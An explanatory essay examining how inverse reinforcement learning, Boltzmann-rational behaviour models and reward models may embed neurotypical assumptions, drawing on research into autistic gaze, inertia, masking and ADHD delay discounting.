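# Neurotypical assumptions in preference learning, reward models and theory-of-mind tests

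## What does it mean for a preference-learning method to assume a model of mind?

Preference learning is AI research that tries to infer what people want from their behaviour, so that a machine can act on it. The behaviour might be how a pilot flies a model helicopter, or which of two chatbot answers a user chooses. Researchers can't observe wants directly, so they build into each method an assumption about how wants show up in behaviour. But this varies between people, and an assumption that suits one kind of person may lead to wrong conclusions about another.

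Suppose a host offers a guest tea, and the guest stays silent and looks away. The guest may not want tea, or may want it but be too shy to say so, or may want it but still be putting an answer together and find that easier without looking at a face. Most hosts would probably take the silence as a polite no. They would be relying on an unstated rule that people who want what is offered look at the person offering it and say yes.

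That rule works poorly for some people. In *Deliberate and Self-Conscious Adaptation of Eye-Contact by Autistic Adults*, a participant called Jason said he wanted the connection that eye contact brings but could not look at people and talk to them meaningfully at the same time. An eye-tracking study of face-to-face conversation, *Altered interactive dynamics of gaze behavior during face-to-face interaction in autistic individuals*, found that autistic participants broke off eye contact more often than neurotypical participants of similar age and IQ. The difference was larger when they were listening, as the guest is. *How do adults and teens with self-declared Autism Spectrum Disorder* discusses several competing theories, including one that autistic people find looking at eyes unpleasant. That may not explain every case, but when a guest looks away for that reason, it isn't evidence of how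 they feel about tea.

### From wanting to doing, and back

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish forward models from inverse models. A forward model predicts actions from beliefs and desires. For example, if someone wants a burger and believes there is a burger place down the street, it predicts that they will walk down the street. An inverse model infers the desire for a burger from the walk. To make that inference, an observer has to work out which desires would have made the action likely, which requires a forward model.

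People constantly attribute beliefs, desires and feelings to others and predict behaviour from them, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Parts of it appear early. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes work by the psychologist Felix Warneken in which eighteen-month-old children watched an adult strain for an object out of reach, or try to open a door with full hands, and helped without prompting.

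Algorithms that learn preferences face a numerical version of the host's problem. A person's preferences are about which outcomes they would rather have. A reward function represents those preferences by assigning a number to how good each outcome is for that person. The behaviour model is the assumed rule that links the reward function to what the person does. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses a behaviour model to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. In Christian's example, a Stanford team that included Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng used a system that inferred, from human pilots' stunts with a radio-controlled helicopter, a numerical description of what the pilots were attempting. The system then learned to fly the stunts from that description.

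A later technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, replaces demonstrations with comparisons. People say which of two video clips looks more like a backflip, or which of two answers they like better, and engineers train a network, called the reward model, on those choices to score new outputs. Inferring preferences from behavior closely resembles human mind-reading, and Jara-Ettinger's *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* treats theory of mind itself as a case of IRL.

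Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an algorithm can't make up for the lack of a behaviour model by watching for longer. They call the link between reward and behaviour a "planner", and they showed that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The guest's silence fits a person who doesn't want tea and acts sensibly, a person who longs for tea and reliably does the opposite of what would get it, or a person with no wants at all who just sits like that. Observing more tea parties would not show which reading is right. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help much either, because reversing the sign of the reward and adjusting the planner to match gives a description about as short as the original.

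The remaining option is to assume something in advance about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions". They argue that people must share some of them, since people's judgements of one another often agree. But they also cite a 1984 comparison by Joan Miller, which found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. On their account, any particular way of dividing behaviour into wants and irrationality reflects the culture and personality of the person doing it. It would be natural to add that person's kind of mind, although their argument doesn't depend on it.

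### Where the assumptions enter

An assumption about minds can enter through the behaviour model, through the starting expectation about what people want, or through the standard that marks a reading as correct. A line of probability theory shows how the behaviour model and the starting expectation combine:

P(want | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | want) × P(want)

The behaviour model gives P(behaviour | want), the probability that someone with a given want would act this way. P(want) is the probability the method assigns to that want before observing the person's behaviour.

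An invented example shows how much the host's starting belief and the host's rule for reading behaviour each matter. The host starts with even odds that the guest wants tea, and believes that people who want tea go silent and look away 10 per cent of the time, while people who don't want it do so 60 per cent of the time. After the guest goes silent and looks away, the host puts the chance that the guest wants tea at one in seven, about 14 per cent. But if this guest goes silent and looks away 60 per cent of the time whatever the offer, the silence carries no information and the right answer is still 50 per cent. The host has become confident for no good reason. If the host keeps the original rule but starts out 90 per cent sure that guests want tea, the estimate after the silence is 60 per cent, and the host pours the tea.

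*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) assigns a probability to each goal an agent might have and assumes that actions are exponentially more likely the more efficiently they lead to the goal. It then inverts this model to infer the agent's goals and beliefs from its actions. The assumption about actions is a version of Boltzmann rationality, the field's usual model of behaviour, which *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also applies to human feedback. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats a correct model of the human as instrumental to identifying the reward function, and points out that several earlier attempts to model human error all assumed that the person's way of acting was fixed over time.

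The standard of correctness is not part of the formula and is easier to overlook. Rum, Genzer and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy and Interest Towards an Autistic Person*, showed 99 non-autistic students a video of an autistic adult telling a personal story. The students reported how they thought the storyteller had felt, and the researchers compared their answers with the storyteller's own reports, which served as the standard. A reward model's standard comes instead from the raters whose comparisons trained it. Christian likens the result to the response that a focus group would approve of most.

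The two standards can give different results for the guest. If a panel of onlookers agrees that the guest obviously refused, an algorithm that infers refusal gets full marks, even if the guest wanted the tea. Judging by the panel also hides faults in the behaviour model, because a model that shares the panel's mistake will look accurate on every test the panel marks.

The source of a real failure isn't always clear. Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025), in *I Hadn't Thought About That*, draw on earlier research to warn that AI hiring tools may take an autistic candidate's lack of eye contact for a lack of confidence. The fault might lie in a learned rule that confident people look at the interviewer, or in the labels, if human raters marked down everyone who looked away in the recordings. More varied recordings could help correct the rule, but they wouldn't fix the labels if the same raters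 marked them.

### Neurotypes, autism and ADHD

A neurotype is a broad kind of cognitive make-up, such as autistic, ADHD or neurotypical. Writers use these words loosely, and Walker (2014) complained in the widely cited glossary *Neurodiversity* that scholars, journalists and even activists got them wrong. Here, neurotypical means having the make-up that a society treats as standard. Neurodivergent means not neurotypical, and includes people who are autistic or have ADHD or dyslexia.

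Some guides instead define the terms by what is most common. *What is neurodiversity?* defines neurotypical people as those whose brains work much as the majority's do. The two definitions usually cover the same people, but they correspond to different ways a method can go wrong. A method can learn the majority's habits because the majority supplied most of the data. It can also learn a norm because someone wrote it into the scoring criteria, in which case no amount of extra data from the minority will remove it.

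Autism, according to WHO's *Autism* (2025), is a diverse group of conditions related to brain development, which about 1 in 127 people had in 2021. Some autistic people live independently and others need lifelong care. Clinicians define autism by difficulties in social communication and restricted and repetitive behaviour. *Neuro-affirmative support for autism, the Double Empathy Problem and monotropism* contrasts this definition with a neurodiversity view, in which disability arises from the interaction between a person and their surroundings. ADHD, or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, involves lasting difficulty in directing attention, restlessness and impulsive action, so it bears fairly directly on the step from wanting something to acting on it.

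Most of the human evidence concerns autism, partly for historical reasons. *A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* recounts that psychologists long favoured the idea that autistic people have a deficit in theory of mind. That idea made autism central to research on how people understand each other's minds, and its critics have mostly studied autism too. Findings about autistic people don't necessarily apply to people with ADHD or dyslexia. They also don't cover all autistic people equally, since a study that depends on interviews or self-reports can only include people able to give them.

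The main alternative to the deficit view is the double empathy problem, the autistic sociologist Damian Milton's claim that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. *The social self* quotes his description of it as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors", so he attributes the failure to the pair rather than to the autistic person.

*All the workplace is a stage* acknowledges that critics dispute how well the evidence supports Milton's account. Even as a hypothesis, it suggests that when a learning algorithm misreads an autistic user, the explanation lies partly in the user's behaviour and partly in the assumptions built in by the designers and the training data.

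### An idealised mind and a neurotypical one

Critics often say that preference learning relies on an unrealistic picture of people. Kirk's *Putting the H Back in RLHF*, for instance, argues that early alignment work (research on making AI systems pursue what people intend) relied on restrictive assumptions about human behaviour. This criticism can mean that a method assumes an idealised mind that nobody has, or that it assumes a kind of mind that some people are closer to having than others.

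There is a strong case that economists' standard chooser, who always picks the option with the highest expected value, is an idealisation. Ho and Griffiths say that the assumption of rationality is false of human beings, and psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented departures from it since the 1970s. But being wrong about everyone doesn't necessarily make a model unfair to anyone in particular.

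The charge of neurotypical bias is that a method misreads neurodivergent people more often than neurotypical people. If a host assumes that anyone who wants tea says yes at once, the host will sometimes misread everyone, because nobody is that consistent. But the host will misread a guest who wants tea one time in ten if the guest says so nine times in ten, and seven times in ten if the guest says so only three times in ten. A list of human biases doesn't show whether such a gap exists between neurotypes. Finding out requires giving people of different neurotypes the same task and measuring how badly the model fits each group. On some tasks, a neurodivergent group might be closer to the rational ideal, and the model would then fit that group better.

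Making a model of human choice more realistic may not make it represent autistic and neurotypical people more equally, and could even entrench the inequality. Ho and Griffiths describe a neural network that learned from human choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles and predicted choices better than every existing psychological theory. The network was trained to predict how often people in a group choose each gamble. At the autism rate that WHO reports, a random sample of 1,000 people would include about eight autistic people, and any differences in their choices would barely shift the averages. A model fitted this way can be far more realistic than the idealised chooser of economics and still describe mostly neurotypical people.

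Alignment researchers have used the vocabulary of neurotypes before, for a different purpose. In 2018 Alex Zhu published *Reframing misaligned AGI's* on the online forum LessWrong. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with at least broadly human-level abilities.) Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave Zhu's posts of that period fifth prize in a contest for alignment research. Zhu's post describes an AI system trained on human approval as a well-meaning personal assistant who is "extremely non-neurotypical". The assistant is a savant at abstract reasoning, has no innate sense of pain, empathy or love, and learned about human values from Wikipedia. The assistant tries hard but takes instructions in a sense the employer never intended, and ruins the task. One commenter objected that the assistant is merely ignorant and that a smarter one would outgrow this. Zhu replied that a system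 might still go through a stage of trying and failing.

The comparison is uncomfortable because autistic people have long had to put up with being likened to robots, as Rizvi and colleagues note. It also presents only the assistant as odd, and takes for granted that the employer whose wishes it keeps missing is normal. Preference learning raises the opposite possibility, that engineers may have built the system around one kind of person, so that it works tolerably well for them but less well for others.

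## What does inverse reinforcement learning assume about how people act on what they want?

Most inverse reinforcement learning models behaviour with one of a few short formulas. None of them includes a term for neurotype or anything else about who the person is, but each assumes a particular way that people get from wanting something to doing it.

### From a driver's route to a reward function

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) wanted to learn what Pittsburgh taxi drivers care about when they choose a route. They collected GPS records of more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 drivers over 12 weeks.

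A state is a situation the person can be in. In the taxi study, it was the stretch of road the cab was on, out of more than 300,000 on the map. An action is something the person can do in a state, such as turning left at the next junction. A transition rule gives the state that follows each action. The reward function gives each state a number, which Ziebart and colleagues built from 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kind of turn. The algorithm estimated how much weight drivers put on each feature. Many methods also include a discount rate, γ, which reduces the value of later rewards. If γ is 0.9 per day, a reward worth 10 today is worth about 4.8 when it is a week away.

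A policy is a rule for what to do in each state. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible, and IRL works in the other direction. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post for an online series on value learning, give the version based on probabilities. The algorithm starts with a probability for each candidate reward function R. For each candidate, it uses the behaviour model to work out how likely a person with that reward function would be to take each action a in the state s where they took it. Then it multiplies:

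P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

This is the formula from the tea example, except that it uses a whole reward function instead of a single want and has one factor for each observed action. Each factor comes from the behaviour model, and the product of the factors is the likelihood.

### Optimal, noisy and maximum-entropy choosers

The early paper *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Under that assumption, a single wrong turn rules out a driver's true reward function. Many reward functions can also make the same behaviour optimal. For example, if every road has a reward of zero, every route is equally good. To choose among these functions, Ng and Russell preferred those that make the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

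Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b))

Here P(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Q(s,a) is the total reward, discounted for delay, that the person can expect from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. The exponential function, exp, turns differences in Q into ratios of probabilities. Dividing by the sum over every available action b makes the probabilities add up to one. β sets how closely behaviour follows Q. When β is zero, the person picks at random, and as β grows, the person comes closer to always picking the best action. If a guest can only accept or refuse tea, and accepting is worth one unit more to them, the guest accepts 73 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 95 per cent when β is 3.

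Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential rule to whole routes, making the probability of a route proportional to the exponential of its total reward. They justified this by the principle of maximum entropy, which means choosing the distribution that matches the observed averages while assuming as little else as possible. This rule can give different predictions from the turn-by-turn rule. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B, and two of them share their first road. The turn-by-turn rule splits drivers evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets half the traffic and the other two get a quarter each. The whole-route rule gives each a third. If real drivers used the three routes equally, an algorithm with the turn-by-turn rule would wrongly infer that they preferred the shared road.

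On trips held back for testing, the whole-route model's predictions matched 79 per cent of the distance driven, compared with 77 per cent for the turn-by-turn model. A later variant, maximum causal entropy, is better at handling actions with uncertain results. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls it the most popular form of IRL.

Ziebart and colleagues made some of the taxi study's assumptions before applying any formula. They chose to fit one collective reward function to all 25 drivers, and they discarded roughly 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too noisy or too "cyclic". This is ordinary data cleaning, since GPS records are messy. But it could have removed trips in which a driver circled a block for a good reason that the map didn't record. The remaining trips would then fit the model better than the drivers' full range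 of trips would.

### Corrections, words and silence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the Boltzmann rule beyond demonstrations. They treat almost anything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options that is often unstated. A designer has to specify the options and a "grounding", which translates each option into something the robot could do, so that the robot can compare the rewards of those translations.

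When someone pushes a robot's arm aside, the options are all the pushes they could have given, each of which corresponds to an altered movement. When someone says "Do not go into the water", the options are all the instructions they could have given. A robot that stayed still would be obeying, but Jeon and colleagues reason that a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so. This inference depends on the speaker having considered that wording. The state of a room can also count as a choice. If nobody has walked on a carpet, the robot can infer that people have been avoiding it.

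Doing nothing also counts as a choice. A person watching a robot can switch it off or leave it alone, and leaving it alone corresponds to whatever the robot was about to do. Suppose a robot is about to pour tea for the silent guest. The tea is worth 1 to a guest who wants it and −1 to one who doesn't, stopping the robot is worth 0, and β is 2. If the robot starts with even odds and the guest doesn't stop it, it then assigns an 88 per cent probability to the guest wanting tea. The host in the earlier example took the same silence as a refusal, because the host and the robot ground silence differently. Both would be wrong to draw any conclusion if the guest was still working out how to respond.

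Jeon and colleagues also propose learning from a person's choice of which kind of feedback to give. If someone switches a robot off when they could have explained the problem, the robot can infer that switching it off was the more fitting response. This inference makes sense if the person finds explaining as easy as switching the robot off.

### What the Boltzmann rule requires of people

Applied this widely, the rule brings several assumptions with it:

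- Action follows evaluation. People work out, at least roughly, what each option is worth, and what they do reflects the result. Steinhardt and Evans raise the case of a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex. An algorithm that records the blow as an ordinary action treats it as evidence of the pilot's values.
- The person is choosing from the options the learner has in mind. If a learner thinks someone can do a thing that they can't, Steinhardt and Evans point out, it may conclude that they place a high value on not doing it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an unstated set of options is risky for this reason.
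- Noise shrinks as the stakes rise. With β at 1, a person choosing between two options picks the worse one 27 per cent of the time when it is worse by one unit, and less than 1 per cent of the time when it is worse by five. Anyone who falters most when the outcome matters most will look as if they don't care.
- The learner knows what the person believes and how they discount the future. Someone who walks to a café that has already closed may seem to have wanted a walk. Someone who puts off a tedious task may seem not to care about finishing it, when in fact they give today's tedium far more weight than tomorrow's. Zheng (2023), in *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that IRL researchers have paid little attention to discounting.
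- Inaction is a choice. Staying silent or staying put gets a probability from the same formula as any other action, so it always counts as evidence about what the person wants, unless the options are equally good under every reward function the learner is considering.

The formula also can't distinguish a person who cares a great deal and acts erratically from one who cares less and acts precisely. Doubling every reward doubles every Q, and because β multiplies Q, halving β at the same time leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This is mostly harmless for one person, since the ranking of outcomes stays the same. It becomes a problem when a system compares people, or gives everyone the same β, because it will then infer weak preferences from erratic behaviour.

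The best defence of the Boltzmann rule is that it requires few assumptions. Jeon and colleagues derive it by assuming that a person's average reward is within some fixed margin of the best available. If a designer knows nothing else about how the person chooses, the Boltzmann rule gives the maximum-entropy distribution over their choices. But designers often know more, because human errors follow patterns. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say that all three standard models (optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy) are misspecified for people, and they doubt that anyone could build a fully correct model outside narrow domains.

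### Why behaviour alone can't supply the model

The result that Armstrong and Mindermann proved, that watching for longer can't make up for a missing behaviour model, takes only a little algebra. Let π be the policy a person follows and let p be a planner, which takes in a reward function and returns a policy. A planner and a reward function fit the person if p(R) = π. Now define an opposite planner, −p, which does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Give it the reward function −R, and the minus signs cancel:

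(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

A taxi driver who likes motorways and plans sensibly takes the same roads as one who hates motorways and reliably picks the route they like least. A machine built to help them would have to do opposite things for each. The Boltzmann rule has the same symmetry in a single choice, because changing the sign of both β and the reward leaves their product unchanged. Researchers exclude the second driver by assuming that β is positive, which is sensible for people but isn't learned from the observed driving.

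Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish the two drivers, and it also favours some absurd accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. In one of the simplest pairs, the person wants nothing, so the reward is zero everywhere and the planner just outputs π. In another, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else, so even a slip of the tongue counts as something they wanted. Either pair needs a program only slightly longer than one that just describes the behaviour.

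A sensible account has to include much more, such as how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their case is weaker because they argue only informally that sensible accounts are more complex, which they call a conjecture, and their measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language. Their stronger argument, the sign reversal, doesn't depend on the conjecture.

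Asking people what they want helps a lot in practice, but it still requires an assumption about how behaviour relates to wants. An answer is also behaviour, and Jeon and colleagues' account of instructions treats it that way. To learn from a yes, a machine must be given a rule that people who say yes usually want the thing. Most people would accept that rule more readily than a theory of what silence or a glance means.

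### Borrowing the model from human observers

Cognitive scientists have a candidate for the missing model, which is the one people use to understand each other. In the account Jara-Ettinger reviews, this is a reinforcement-learning model that people can run forwards or backwards. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested a version of this idea in three experiments in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009).

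Their participants watched a small circle move around a simple maze. The experimenters said it was an intelligent alien, and in the first two experiments they asked which of three marked places it was heading for. The model assumed that aliens prefer short paths and choose between moves by the Boltzmann rule. It penalized standing still as much as taking a step, to represent a desire for "continual progress toward the goal", so pausing was inefficient by definition. If an alien went around a wall that had a gap in it, participants inferred that it probably wasn't going to the place directly beyond the gap, and the model's estimates showed the same pattern.

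In the first experiment, the best model, which let aliens change their minds, had a correlation of 0.97 with participants' ratings. A crude rule based only on the alien's latest move reached 0.96, so the experiment barely distinguished the two. In the third experiment, a harder test, participants saw aliens take repeated detours and predicted their next route. A model that allowed for intermediate goals reached 0.96, while the others reached 0.54 at most.

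The models also differed in how much noise gave the best fit. In the first experiment, the model that gave each alien one fixed goal fitted best with β at 0.5, because it had no way to account for a detour except as error. The best value rose to 2 when Baker and colleagues allowed changes of mind, and to 2.5 when they allowed intermediate goals, where a higher β means less noise. The paths were the same, so some of the apparent irrationality came from the narrow range of goals the modellers had allowed.

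All these correlations measure agreement with observers. The experimenters designed the paths themselves, so no actor's wants could confirm or contradict an observer's reading. The β values therefore describe what observers expected of aliens. They were lower in the second experiment, and Baker and colleagues suggest this was partly because participants were told that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. The model falls on the inverse side of the distinction that Ho and Griffiths draw, because it describes how people think about other people's decisions, and it may do that very well while being a poor guide to how anyone decides.

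The 55 observers, in groups of 16, 16 and 23, came from MIT's subject pool. Baker and colleagues report how many were men and women but not their neurotypes, and they compared the models with averaged ratings. At the worldwide autism rate, a random sample of 55 people would more likely than not include no autistic people. A university subject pool isn't a random sample, so the number could have been higher, but averaging would have hidden any difference in how autistic participants interpreted the aliens' behavior. Baker and colleagues say future research should directly test the model's background assumptions, including that an agent's moves have the results it intends.

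*Theory of Mind and Preference Learning* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on both subjects, is explicit about its reference group. It suggests giving machines some of the tests that psychologists give children. In the study behind one test, autistic and non-autistic children all made correct moral judgements. The non-autistic children then cooperated differently with a nice child and a naughty one, while the autistic children treated both the same. Langley and colleagues write that if a machine performs more like an autistic child, the model needs further work. But the autistic children had judged correctly, so the machine would lose marks for how it acted on a correct judgement.

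## Whose behaviour departs from those assumptions?

Psychologists have tested some of the assumptions behind IRL by giving the same task to people of different neurotypes. The only evidence on the other assumptions comes from first-hand accounts. Searches of research databases turned up no study that ran IRL on demonstrations by people diagnosed as autistic or with ADHD, so the algorithmic errors described here are inferences from the formulas.

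### Looking away

An algorithm that treats each glance at a face as a choice will infer from few glances that a person finds company unrewarding. Some psychologists have reasoned similarly. Their social motivation hypothesis holds that autistic people have an innately reduced interest in social interaction because their brains process social rewards differently. According to *Reward processing differences in autism*, this claim rests largely on how seldom autistic people show certain social behaviours, which researchers chose from a neurotypical point of view. But someone may look away for other reasons, such as anxiety.

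*Anti-ableism and scientific accuracy in autism research* summarises a well-known case against the hypothesis, made in 2019 by the psychologists Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar. They argued that autistic people say they want relationships, and that there are other explanations for how they come across. They also argued that social motivation doesn't depend on one person alone, because how others interpret someone's conduct affects how they respond, and so what happens next. This last argument raises a problem for IRL. If colleagues stop inviting someone who looks away, that person will eat lunch alone more often, and an algorithm that treats the colleagues' behaviour as fixed will count each lunch alone as further evidence that the person prefers to be alone.

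Some measurements support Jaswal and Akhtar. In the eye-tracking study *Social attention in anorexia nervosa and autism spectrum disorder*, autistic participants spent less time looking at faces than the comparison group did, but difficulties with social motivation didn't predict how long participants looked. *Communication in Autistic Adults* (De Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on conversation that links more mutual gaze to higher rapport when both people are non-autistic, and to lower rapport when both are autistic. An algorithm that learned to infer rapport from gaze in non-autistic pairs would therefore get the direction of the relationship wrong for autistic pairs.

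Some evidence supports the hypothesis. Autistic adolescents and adults report less social interest on average than their peers, although many report a lot. *Diminished Social Motivation Negatively Impacts Reputation Management* found that boys who took less pleasure in company also flattered people less, though the researchers warn against reading much into a correlation. Brain imaging has given the hypothesis less support. *Selective Mutism and Its Relations to Social Anxiety Disorder and Autism Spectrum* cites a meta-analysis in which autistic people's atypical responses to rewards were no stronger for social rewards than for other kinds.

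Social motivation probably varies a great deal among autistic people. *Social Cognition, Social Skill, and Social Motivation Minimally Predict Social Interaction Outcomes* cites several studies in which most autistic adolescents and adults wanted friendships about as much as non-autistic people did. An algorithm that inferred low social interest from averted eyes would be wrong about autistic people more often than right.

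### Wanting without starting

The Boltzmann rule assumes that people who value an option will tend to take it. Autistic people use the word "inertia" for difficulty starting, stopping or switching activities even when they try. Buckle, Leadbitter and colleagues (2021), in *No Way Out Except From External Intervention*, held six focus groups on inertia with 32 autistic adults. One participant, Sam, went to make a drink and realised an hour later that they were still standing in front of the kettle. Lisa wanted to read a book right next to her but didn't move for three hours. Daniel would lie in bed thirsty with a drink almost within reach, though he was able to play with his phone.

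An algorithm watching Daniel would wrongly infer that he preferred the phone to the drink. Suppose Lisa wants to read every evening but manages to start on only three in ten. With β at 1, the Boltzmann rule puts the value of reading 0.85 units below that of sitting still. Watching her for more evenings would only make the algorithm more confident in this error.

Watching more closely might not help either, because several participants described feeling little strain while they were stuck. Erin compared being stuck to passively watching herself not send a text message she wanted to send. Buckle and colleagues also cite a case study of an autistic girl whom others considered severely non-compliant. When researchers asked her to squeeze a hand grip, they detected signs of mental effort even when her muscles were inactive.

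The rule also implies that people get more reliable as the stakes rise. That was true of Naomi, who failed for weeks to send a friend a cake recipe while the friend kept saying there was no pressure, then sent it at once when the friend needed it for the next day. But Margaret planned to cook the week's meals on Sundays, and the pressure to do it that day stopped her from cooking and left her panicking all day. An algorithm applying this rule would infer from her not cooking that she cared little about the meals.

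Inertia can also make an activity look more valuable than it is. *Understanding phenomenological experiences of autistic inertia using online community discourse* (Ward, Popazov and colleagues, 2026) analysed 501 Reddit posts and 9,955 comments. People wrote that excitement and enjoyment didn't make it easier to start. They also described being unable to stop, sometimes going without food or sleep. By the usual reasoning, someone who skips meals to continue a task must value the task more than eating.

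These accounts show that some people's actions don't match their wants in this way, but not how common this is or how much more often it happens to autistic people than to others. Buckle and colleagues recruited people who got stuck, without a comparison group. Of the 32 participants, 24 reported a diagnosis of anxiety, 20 of depression and 8 of ADHD, any of which might contribute to getting stuck. Buckle, who is autistic and has severe difficulties of this kind, acknowledges believing beforehand that anxiety alone couldn't explain inertia. Ward and colleagues couldn't confirm that every Reddit user was autistic.

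Both studies also depend on people who can describe their experience in words. De Marchena and colleagues report that in long-term studies of people diagnosed as children, between 35 and 46 per cent took the version of a standard autism assessment meant for those who don't speak in phrases. Hardly anything is known about how people in this group experience inertia, though it could matter at least as much to them.

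### Behaving for an audience

Masking means hiding or compensating for neurodivergent traits to pass as neurotypical. *Applications of identity-based theories to understand the impact of stigma and camouflaging* (Rivera and Bennetto, 2023) reviews research on how and why autistic people mask. Some suppress the repetitive movements they use to stimulate or soothe themselves. Some copy the people around them, or drink alcohol to feel more sociable. They mask to be accepted, to get on at work or to avoid stigma, and many say they find it stressful and would rather be themselves.

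Someone who masks may fit the Boltzmann rule well. They weigh the effort of sitting still against the risk of looking odd, and decide to sit still. The method goes wrong if the reward function includes posture and eye contact but leaves out what other people will think. An algorithm can then explain the behaviour only by inferring that the person likes sitting still and looking at faces. A machine acting on that inference would arrange more of both, even at home, where the person could otherwise stop masking. People who provide training demonstrations may also be masking, since a camera or an experimenter is an audience too.

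The error would probably be worst for people who most fear being judged. Rivera and Bennetto cite one study in which autistic people who perceived more stigma reported more masking. In another study they cite, people with a stronger sense of autistic identity masked less if they were also more open about being autistic. So two autistic people who want the same thing could behave quite differently, depending on how safe each feels.

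It is harder to say whether masking makes autistic people's behaviour a worse guide to what they want than non-autistic people's behaviour. Most people behave differently when watched. The flattery study starts from evidence that autistic people do less to manage their reputations, which seems to conflict with the research on masking. The two might be compatible if hiding a trait to avoid trouble differs from complimenting people to win favour, but that is a guess.

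### Impatience or inconsistency

There is much more numerical evidence on ADHD, most of it from questions such as "Would you prefer $30 today or $35 in 80 days?" Psychologists often score the answers with this formula:

V = A / (1 + kD)

V is what a delayed reward is worth to the person now, A is its amount, D is the delay and k is how steeply the person discounts. Someone with a k of about 0.002 per day would value the two offers equally, and someone with a higher k would take the $30.

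People with ADHD choose a smaller sum now over a larger sum later more often than people without ADHD. *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder and Monetary Delay Discounting* (Jackson and MacKillop, 2016) pooled 25 comparisons covering 3,913 people and found a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with ADHD prefers immediate money more strongly than about two-thirds of the comparison group, so the two groups overlap heavily. The figures for children and adults were similar. However, according to *Do ADHD Symptoms, Executive Function, and Study Strategies Predict Temporal Reward Discounting*, six of the seven adult studies recruited through clinics, which may have missed people who were coping well.

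An algorithm that assumes everyone discounts at the same rate would interpret a choice of $30 now over $35 later as a sign that the person doesn't care much about what the $35 would buy. That would be wrong if the person discounts steeply. It would also be wrong if people with ADHD have an unusually strong aversion to delay itself, which is the explanation Marx, Hacker and colleagues (2018) favour in *ADHD and the Choice of Small Immediate Over Larger Delayed Rewards* after pooling 37 comparisons. Someone with that aversion could want the later reward as much as anybody and still give up the extra money to avoid the wait.

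In some respects the usual model of discounting doesn't fit people without ADHD either. In *Using quantitative trait in adults with ADHD to test predictions of dual-process*, adults chose between 100 Swedish kronor in one day and 110 in two days. Most people in both groups waited, but 32 per cent of participants with ADHD and 18 per cent of the others took the sooner payment. Both groups became more patient when the sooner payment was further in the future. Most IRL uses a constant discount rate γ, under which delaying both payments by the same amount shouldn't change people's choices. Fixing this mistake would therefore help people with and without ADHD.

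Gabrieli-Seri, Ert and Pollak (2022), in *Symptoms of Attention Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder*, question whether impatience is the right description, pointing out that earlier studies used offers for which waiting was the better choice. With such offers, an erratic person who picks the better option six times in ten would take the immediate money 40 per cent of the time, and would seem impatient beside a careful person who picks the better option nine times in ten and so takes the immediate money only 10 per cent of the time. If taking the money now were the better choice, the same erratic person would wait 40 per cent of the time and seem more patient than the careful one.

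Gabrieli-Seri and colleagues asked online workers to choose between taking money immediately and waiting, in experiments with 175 and 86 participants. When waiting was better, people with more ADHD symptoms chose the immediate money more often. When the immediate money was better, people with the most symptoms were more likely to wait. That second result is fairly fragile. It appeared only when the researchers fitted a curve, which explained 10 per cent of the variation, and in the first experiment it lost significance once they put back participants excluded for answering too fast. Symptoms were much more strongly linked to inconsistent choices. In the first experiment, symptoms explained about a third of the variation in how consistent people's choices were, whichever option was better. Both experiments measured self-reported symptoms, not diagnoses.

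Gabrieli-Seri and colleagues cite an experiment by Dekkers and others in which people with ADHD took bad gambles more often than the comparison group, and good gambles less often. *Computational Psychiatry of ADHD* describes a study of adolescents in which the ADHD group had a higher "decision temperature", equivalent to a lower β. It also notes that steep discounting and variable choices tend to occur together.

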